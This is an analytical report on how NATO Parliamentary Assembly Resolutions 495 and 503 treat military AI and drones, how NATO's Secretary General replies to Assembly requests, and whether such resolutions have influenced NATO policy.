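Some of these requests are easier to check than anything in Resolution 495, because it is clear whether an exercise includes uncrewed systems, and the planning process already sets out what each Ally should supply. The request about civilian airspace points to a practical difficulty that Ukraine does not have in the same form, because its airspace is closed to civilian flights.

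### Resolutions 495 and 503 side by side

Much of Resolution 503 follows the wording of Resolution 495, with "uncrewed systems" in place of "AI", which makes the differences between the two easier to see.

| Matter | Resolution 495 (2024) | Resolution 503 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Why leadership matters | To keep NATO's edge and ensure responsible use (paragraph 1) | To keep NATO's edge (paragraph 1) |
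| Pace of innovation | A challenge for civilian oversight and regulation (paragraph 5) | Opportunities and challenges for armed forces, with a warning not to overlook the law (paragraph 5) |
| Joint efforts | Aware of operational, ethical and legal challenges (request a) | Nearly the same words, with civilian oversight added to the challenges (request a) |
| Joint standards | Data problems and gaps between systems (request b) | Links to older equipment, and use in all exercises (request c) |
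| Governance | A coherent framework that keeps pace with technology (request e) | The same, word for word (request f) |
| Autonomous weapons | Need for an international convention (paragraph 3) | No mention |
| NATO's six AI principles | Reaffirmed (paragraph 6) | No mention |
| Public trust | Raise awareness and ensure ethical use (request d) | No mention |
| Universal norms | Support their development (request j) | No mention |
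| Ukraine | No mention | Praise, lessons and industrial cooperation (paragraph 6, request e) |
| Defence planning | No mention | Two requests (g and h) |

Resolution 503 could repeat the governance request from Resolution 495 unchanged because the request names no technology. Both versions call for "ethical and legal guidelines" to be put into practice, but the meaning is slightly different. In Resolution 495, a reader can take these guidelines to include the Principles of Responsible Use, which the Assembly reaffirms a few paragraphs earlier. Resolution 503 identifies no guidelines, so governments have to work out which ones to apply.

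The Assembly still addressed ethics and law in 2025. Paragraph 5 of Resolution 503 warns that the rush to deploy drones must not lead armed forces to overlook international law or binding rules of engagement. This is in one respect more pointed than anything in Resolution 495, because it identifies a specific danger and its cause. But the warning is in the preamble, and the requests cover ethics and law only in one clause of request a and in the recycled request f.

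Resolution 503 does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It uses "autonomy" once, in paragraph 7, where the Assembly supports DIANA's 2026 focus on "autonomy and unmanned systems". But the resolution does not mention the convention that the Assembly had considered necessary eleven months earlier.

#### Possible reasons for the omission

The simplest explanation is that the two resolutions have different subjects. Many drones have a human pilot, and the committee had just dealt with AI. Assembly resolutions do not expire, so the paragraph on a convention remained the Assembly's view without being repeated. But the subjects overlap considerably. In Resolution 495 the Assembly listed autonomous systems among the ways AI would change warfare, and a drone that can find its target without a radio link is attractive because an enemy can jam the link.

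Recent Russian incursions into the airspace of Poland, Lithuania and Estonia, which Resolution 499 mentions, may also have made the delegates in Ljubljana more interested in getting drones and defences quickly than in limiting future weapons. This would fit the resolution's emphasis on production and exercises, but it would not explain why the text includes a warning about international law and does not mention the convention.

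Someone may also have wanted to avoid a dispute. Allied governments disagree about a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the subject is more awkward in a text about buying drones than in one about AI in general. The committee's unanimous vote in 2024 suggests that legislators could accept the paragraph then, but delegations change after elections, and later ones might not. The text of Resolution 503 is consistent with all these explanations. The first draft and its amendments would be better evidence, because they would show whether the resolution ever included a reference to the convention.

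A general loss of interest in AI is less plausible, because in Resolution 498, adopted the same day, the Assembly expresses concern that authoritarian regimes misuse AI to increase the scale and speed of their interference. It asks governments to regulate AI and social media platforms in particular, while protecting freedom of speech. "To regulate" is a clearer instruction than Resolution 495's request to "build on existing approaches". Resolution 498 also covers disinformation, which Resolution 495 omits. The Assembly therefore asked that day for binding rules on AI that spreads falsehoods, but did not mention rules for AI in weapons.

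### The committee's programme for 2026

NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte addressed the Assembly's 72nd annual session in Berlin on 23 November 2026, according to NATO (2026). Euronews' *Berlin* (2026) reported that the four-day meeting centred on Russia's war against Ukraine and on strengthening European defence.

The three reports that the STC planned for the year continue the themes of Resolutions 493 and 503 more than those of Resolution 495. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly lists one by Thordis Kolbrun Reykfjord Gylfadottir of Iceland on protecting research from rivals, and one by Clement on financing defence start-ups. Clement's subject is the "valley of death", the period between a working prototype and a long-term government contract, when many young companies run out of money. These failures are also an obstacle to the rapid production sought in request d of Resolution 503.

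The third planned report, by Zan Mahnic of Slovenia, addresses the cost of stopping drones, about which Resolution 503 makes no request. It covers directed energy weapons, such as lasers, which can destroy a drone with a beam instead of a missile. Each shot uses mainly electricity, so it can cost far less than an interceptor. However, the weapon itself is expensive, and fog or rain can weaken a laser. According to the outline, current responses to drones are unsustainable in the long run, and the report will include recommendations for Allies that may not be developing such weapons themselves.

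## How has NATO's Secretary General replied, and have the resolutions had any effect?

The Secretary General usually welcomes an Assembly resolution in general terms and lists what NATO is already doing. He tends to respond to awkward requests by pointing to another organisation, or to leave them unanswered. The replies of January 2012 and February 2020 are public, and each covers one text from the Science and Technology Committee. Searches found no copy of the replies to Resolutions 472, 495 and 503, although NATO's practice suggests that all three exist. There is no firm evidence that any of the technology resolutions changed what NATO or a member government did.

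### Does NATO have to answer?

Leona Alleslev, who wrote the STC's 2018 report on technology, said in Canada's defence committee on 8 February 2018 that there was "no real obligation on NATO's part to respond" to the Assembly's recommendations or to adopt them (openparliament.ca, 2018). David Hobbs, speaking for the Assembly, answered that every recommendation gets a written reply. Both can be right, because NATO can reply to a recommendation without accepting it.

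An internal memo by NATO (1964) describes how officials prepared their answers before the written procedure began. The legislators had adopted 22 recommendations in November 1963, and their president, Georg Kliesing, asked Secretary General Dirk Stikker for action on them. NATO's staff drafted comments, which Stikker submitted to the governments' representatives for approval. He called the comments "fairly general in scope", though longer than in earlier years. He was also worried about the workload and suggested hiring an officer to track the legislators' business. Kliesing conceded that the large number of recommendations reduced their impact.

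If NATO still works this way, a reply cannot go further than the most reluctant government allows, and a failure to answer a request is more likely to be deliberate than an oversight. The 2012 document also looks like the work of several offices. Its cover is dated January 2012, but its comments on chemical and biological weapons describe meetings in November and December 2011 as still to come.

### The reply on cyber defence

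The plenary adopted Resolution 459, the STC's text on cyber defence, on 14 October 2019. It has 11 requests, lettered a to m with i and l skipped. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, answered in a little over a page. The table sets the main requests beside his answers, both taken from the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's collection of February 2020.

| Request | Stoltenberg's answer | Date of the decision he cited |
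|---|---|---|
| a. Fulfil national commitments, including the Cyber Defence Pledge | All Allies had made progress, but funding and trained staff remained a problem | 2016 |
| b. Adopt a NATO cyberspace doctrine by the end of 2019 | No mention | None |
| c. Redouble efforts in ten areas, including exercises and partnerships | A new operations centre, a yearly exercise, and work with industry and the EU | 2018, for the centre |
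| d. Strongly consider offering cyber effects for NATO operations | Nine Allies had publicly offered theirs | 2018 |
| f. Stay ambiguous about when a cyber attack counts as an armed attack | A cyber attack "could" lead Allies to invoke collective defence; no threshold given | 2014 |
| g. Reduce the risk of escalation, partly by supporting norms | NATO "itself does not set norms", but supports work at the UN and the OSCE | None |
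| h and j. Consult on persistent cyber campaigns and counter them | Allies had agreed a guide to possible responses | February 2019 |
| k. Attribute attacks promptly and in coordination, when feasible | Attribution is a national decision, which Allies may coordinate when appropriate | 2018 |

Cyber effects are the results of operations in computer networks, such as shutting down an enemy's command system. An Ally that offers them carries out the operation itself and keeps control of its tools. Nine of NATO's 29 members at the time, fewer than a third, had publicly made such an offer. This figure is useful because a legislator could ask a minister whether their own country was one of the nine.

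The doctrine was the only request with a deadline, and governments had just eleven weeks to meet it. The deadline had passed by February 2020, so Stoltenberg could have reported either success or a delay. The Assembly had a similar experience with a 2011 resolution on cyber security, which asked NATO to make its computer incident response service fully operational by the end of 2012. According to the Assembly, the reply mentioned a new cyber policy and an action plan, but neither the service nor the date. A deadline in Resolution 495 would therefore not have guaranteed a clear answer, but it would have made an evasive one easier to notice.

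Every decision for which Stoltenberg gave a date predated the resolution. He was reporting work that NATO would have done without it, and he did not claim otherwise. A reply like this has some value to legislators as an official progress report, but it is not evidence that they changed anything.

The Secretary General's disclaimer about norms concerned the behaviour of states in cyberspace, and NATO soon took a bolder position on new technology. In September 2021, NATO LibGuides' *NATO News* listed an item in which the Deputy Secretary General promised that NATO would "set the standard for ethical use of new technologies". NATO began work on a certification standard for AI in February 2023. A similar disclaimer would therefore be a less convincing answer to Resolution 495, at least on standards for NATO's own members.

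### Endorsement, redirection and silence

The Secretary General tends to reply most warmly to requests that match existing policy. In 2011 the STC presented Resolution 391, which called for stronger international efforts against biological and chemical weapons. The Secretary General replied that NATO could "fully" subscribe to this appeal. All Allies already supported the two treaties on these weapons, so agreeing required no change in policy. The Secretary General also supported universal membership of the treaties, as the Assembly had requested, but did not take up its more practical requests on vaccines and protecting infrastructure.

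NATO is more guarded when the Assembly proposes a new body. In Resolution 389, from the same year, the Assembly suggested that the Secretary General form three task forces on defence budgets and procurement. NATO duly took note of the proposal and repeated its argument that small groups of countries should buy equipment together. It did not say whether the task forces would be set up.

Resolution 454 of 2019 is the clearest case of redirection. The Assembly asked governments to consider having a structure within NATO monitor democracy in member and candidate countries. Stoltenberg implicitly refused, replying that organisations such as the UN, the OSCE and the Council of Europe were "well placed" to monitor elections, courts and the media. His argument was reasonable, since those organisations already had experience of the work, but it did not address the Assembly's reason for wanting the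 structure inside NATO, which was that democratic values hold the Alliance together.

Stoltenberg gave a similar, noncommittal reply to another request from 2019. In Resolution 458, the Assembly suggested opening a NATO partnership programme to countries in sub-Saharan Africa. He answered that it was up to those countries to approach NATO, and added that Ghana had recently shown interest.

Stoltenberg also did not respond to a fairly modest proposal in Resolution 457, which asked governments to consider creating a centre at NATO to help members strengthen their democratic institutions. He opened his reply by welcoming the resolution's support for NATO and its call for closer relations with the EU, but did not mention the centre.

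The Secretary General sometimes responds to preambles too. In the preamble to Resolution 455 of 2019, on nuclear deterrence, the Assembly encouraged the extension of New START. Stoltenberg noted that renewal was under consideration and praised the reductions achieved under the START agreements, but he did not call for an extension. The Secretary General could have responded similarly to the convention on autonomous weapons in Resolution 495, acknowledging the subject without taking a position on which Allies disagree.

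### Did Resolution 472 influence NATO?

Resolution 472 probably did not prompt NATO's first AI strategy, although NATO released the strategy on 22 October 2021, eleven days after the plenary adopted the resolution. VentureBeat reported that NATO had announced in July that it was "currently finalizing" what appears to have been the same document. Thirty governments could hardly have negotiated it in eleven days.

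On arms control, the Assembly may even have taken the ideas from NATO. Stoltenberg said in October 2019 that Allies needed to consider "new rules and standards for emerging technologies", according to NATO. He returned to the subject in a speech on 6 September 2021, five weeks before the vote on Resolution 472. According to NATO's account, he asked Allies to use NATO more for dialogue on arms control, argued that China had a responsibility to take part, and wanted Allies to address how AI and autonomous systems affect arms control.

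The draft of Resolution 472 was similar. It urged Allies to make better use of NATO as a platform for debating arms control, according to Nus Ghani's website, which also reported calls to draw China into talks. Ghani had presumably begun work before September, so she may not have taken the ideas from Stoltenberg. Legislators and NATO officials attend many of the same meetings and read much of the same research.

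Some statements by NATO's Secretaries General came after Resolution 472, so the resolution could have influenced them. The Japan Times (2023) reported that in April 2023 Stoltenberg wanted NATO to engage with China and "perhaps agree on some rules of the road" for the responsible use of military AI. Request g of the resolution also uses the phrase "rules of the road". In March 2026, according to NATO, the Secretary General told a conference that AI could strengthen the verification of arms control agreements, an idea that appears in request h.

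These parallels are weak evidence. "Rules of the road" is a common phrase in diplomacy, and Stoltenberg was already thinking about rules for new technologies two years before the resolution. More than four years passed between request h and the speech on verification, and many other people made the same suggestion in that time. A speech or internal paper that credited the Assembly would be much stronger evidence.

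### Resolution 495 and decisions already made

The effect of Resolution 495 is harder to test because it welcomed an AI strategy that NATO had revised four months earlier. Much of NATO's current work on military AI will fit both texts. If an Ally builds a shared testing site or trains its officers to use AI, it may be following the strategy, the resolution or its own plans.

NATO does sometimes acknowledge outside texts, and in its revised strategy it says that responsible adoption of AI should "reflect" a UN General Assembly resolution. A similar reference to Resolution 495 in a later strategy would at least show that officials had used it. The best evidence of an effect would be a government acting on a request that none had already planned to meet. For example, a defence ministry might start giving priority to AI companies that respect NATO's principles, as proposed in request h, and cite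 the resolution as its reason.

### The Assembly's comparisons with summit results

The Assembly has twice compared its requests with what NATO leaders decided, both times in policy briefs. *2022 NATO Strategic Concept & Assembly Recommendations* (2022) compares 21 recommendations with the Strategic Concept, the document that sets NATO's long-term direction. *NATO Washington Summit* (2024) covers the July 2024 summit. Each brief carries a notice that it does not, or does not necessarily, represent the Assembly's official view.

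Neither brief is a direct test of a technology resolution. The first is based on a contribution that the Standing Committee approved in February 2022 and on two later declarations. The second relies mainly on Declarations 489 and 490, which the plenary adopted six weeks before the summit. The briefs are still useful because readers can compare the dates of the requests with the dates of the decisions.

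| What the Assembly wanted | Result, according to its briefs | What the dates suggest |
|---|---|---|
| More investment in new technologies (February 2022) | In the Strategic Concept, with an accelerator and innovation fund agreed in Madrid | NATO had announced a fund of about $1 billion in October 2021 |
| Principles of responsible use (February 2022) | In the Strategic Concept | NATO had adopted its principles for AI in October 2021 |
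| A long-term strategy on Russia (May 2024) | Leaders asked for recommendations by the 2025 summit | The Assembly asked first, by six weeks |
| Recognition that Ukraine's path to membership is irreversible (May 2024) | In the Washington declaration | The Assembly asked first, by six weeks |
| A centre for democratic resilience at NATO's headquarters (since about 2019) | Not created | The Assembly had asked for five years |

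The two technology successes from 2022 look less impressive given the earlier decisions. The Strategic Concept gave these policies more weight, and the Assembly may have helped keep them on the agenda, but the Assembly did not originate them. The technology passage in the 2024 brief mentions the revised AI strategy, DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund, then concludes that the summit's language is "in line with" recent Assembly texts without naming any.

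The word "irreversible" is a more plausible example of the Assembly's influence. It is specific and was politically sensitive, and the Assembly used it shortly before NATO's leaders did. But summit declarations take weeks to negotiate, and governments or Ukraine may have been pressing for the same word. The records of those talks would show who proposed it.

The Assembly and NATO's leaders can also influence each other on the same subject. In May 2024 the Assembly asked for a long-term strategy on Russia. In July, NATO leaders ordered recommendations on one in time for the summit in The Hague. Resolution 494, which the Assembly adopted that November, set the same deadline for a common approach.

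The briefs are selective, but they include failures. The 2022 brief expresses regret that the Strategic Concept does not cover outreach to young people, and notes that leaders did not make the defence spending guideline a permanent minimum. Their assessments of other points are generous. Phrases such as "aligns well" and "corresponds very well" describe a similarity between two texts, which does not show that either side influenced the other.

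NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, is the first summit declaration since Resolution 503. Any overlap with the Assembly's requests on AI or drones would need the same check. Allied governments had seen the effect of drones in Ukraine and did not need a resolution to take an interest in them.

### A request that NATO did not grant

The proposal for a centre for democratic resilience is the easiest of the Assembly's requests to trace. Stoltenberg said nothing about it in 2020. The Assembly then made it the second of its 21 recommendations for the Strategic Concept, but leaders left it out. According to the 2022 brief, the proposal had "near-unanimous support among Allied governments", which was not enough because NATO decides by consensus.

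In July 2024 the Assembly's president, Gerald Connolly, argued for the centre in a speech to the heads of state and government in Washington. They did not create it, and Allies still had no consensus in November, despite the speech, the Assembly's resolutions and a formal contribution. This suggests that repeated appeals, even directly to leaders, cannot overcome the opposition of a few governments. That is discouraging for a convention on autonomous weapons, on which disagreement is wider.

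The Assembly has had more success when it has asked for something governments were already considering. In October 2019, it asked NATO to update the Strategic Concept in Resolutions 454 and 457. NATO leaders agreed that December to begin a "forward-looking reflection process" and adopted a new concept in June 2022. The Assembly was early, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine would probably have forced a revision anyway.

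### Other routes to influence

Legislators may have more effect when they talk to officials before a decision than when they vote on a text afterwards. At the Lisbon session in October 2021, Benedetta Berti, the head of the Secretary General's policy planning unit, briefed the Standing Committee on the plans for the Strategic Concept, according to the Parliament of Canada. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's news archive lists a discussion of the concept with the North Atlantic Council on 21 February 2022. The Standing Committee approved its contribution the next day, four months before the summit. Resolution 495 came after the AI strategy had been revised, so it could affect only how governments carried the strategy out.

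In November 2022, Yehor Chernev, who led Ukraine's delegation, described a less direct way for resolutions to have an effect. The plenary had just adopted a resolution supporting the Crimean Platform, Ukraine's diplomatic initiative to recover Crimea. Chernev argued that the text reflected the mood among Western legislators and therefore influenced their countries' leaders, according to the Crimean Tatar Resource Center's *NATO Parliamentary Assembly adopted a resolution in support of the Crimean Platform* (2022). This is plausible for a subject such as Ukraine, where governments need their parliaments to approve aid, although Chernev had an interest in presenting the vote as important. The argument is weaker for technical standards on military AI, which few voters or party leaders follow closely.

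The resolutions could also have an effect through national parliaments. In 2012 the Danish parliament sent the Secretary General's comments to its foreign policy committee as well as to its Assembly delegation. But no parliament or government is known to have cited Resolution 472, 495 or 503 as a reason for a law, a budget decision or a change of policy. Smaller effects, such as a delegate using Resolution 495 to prepare a question for a defence minister, would be harder to find.
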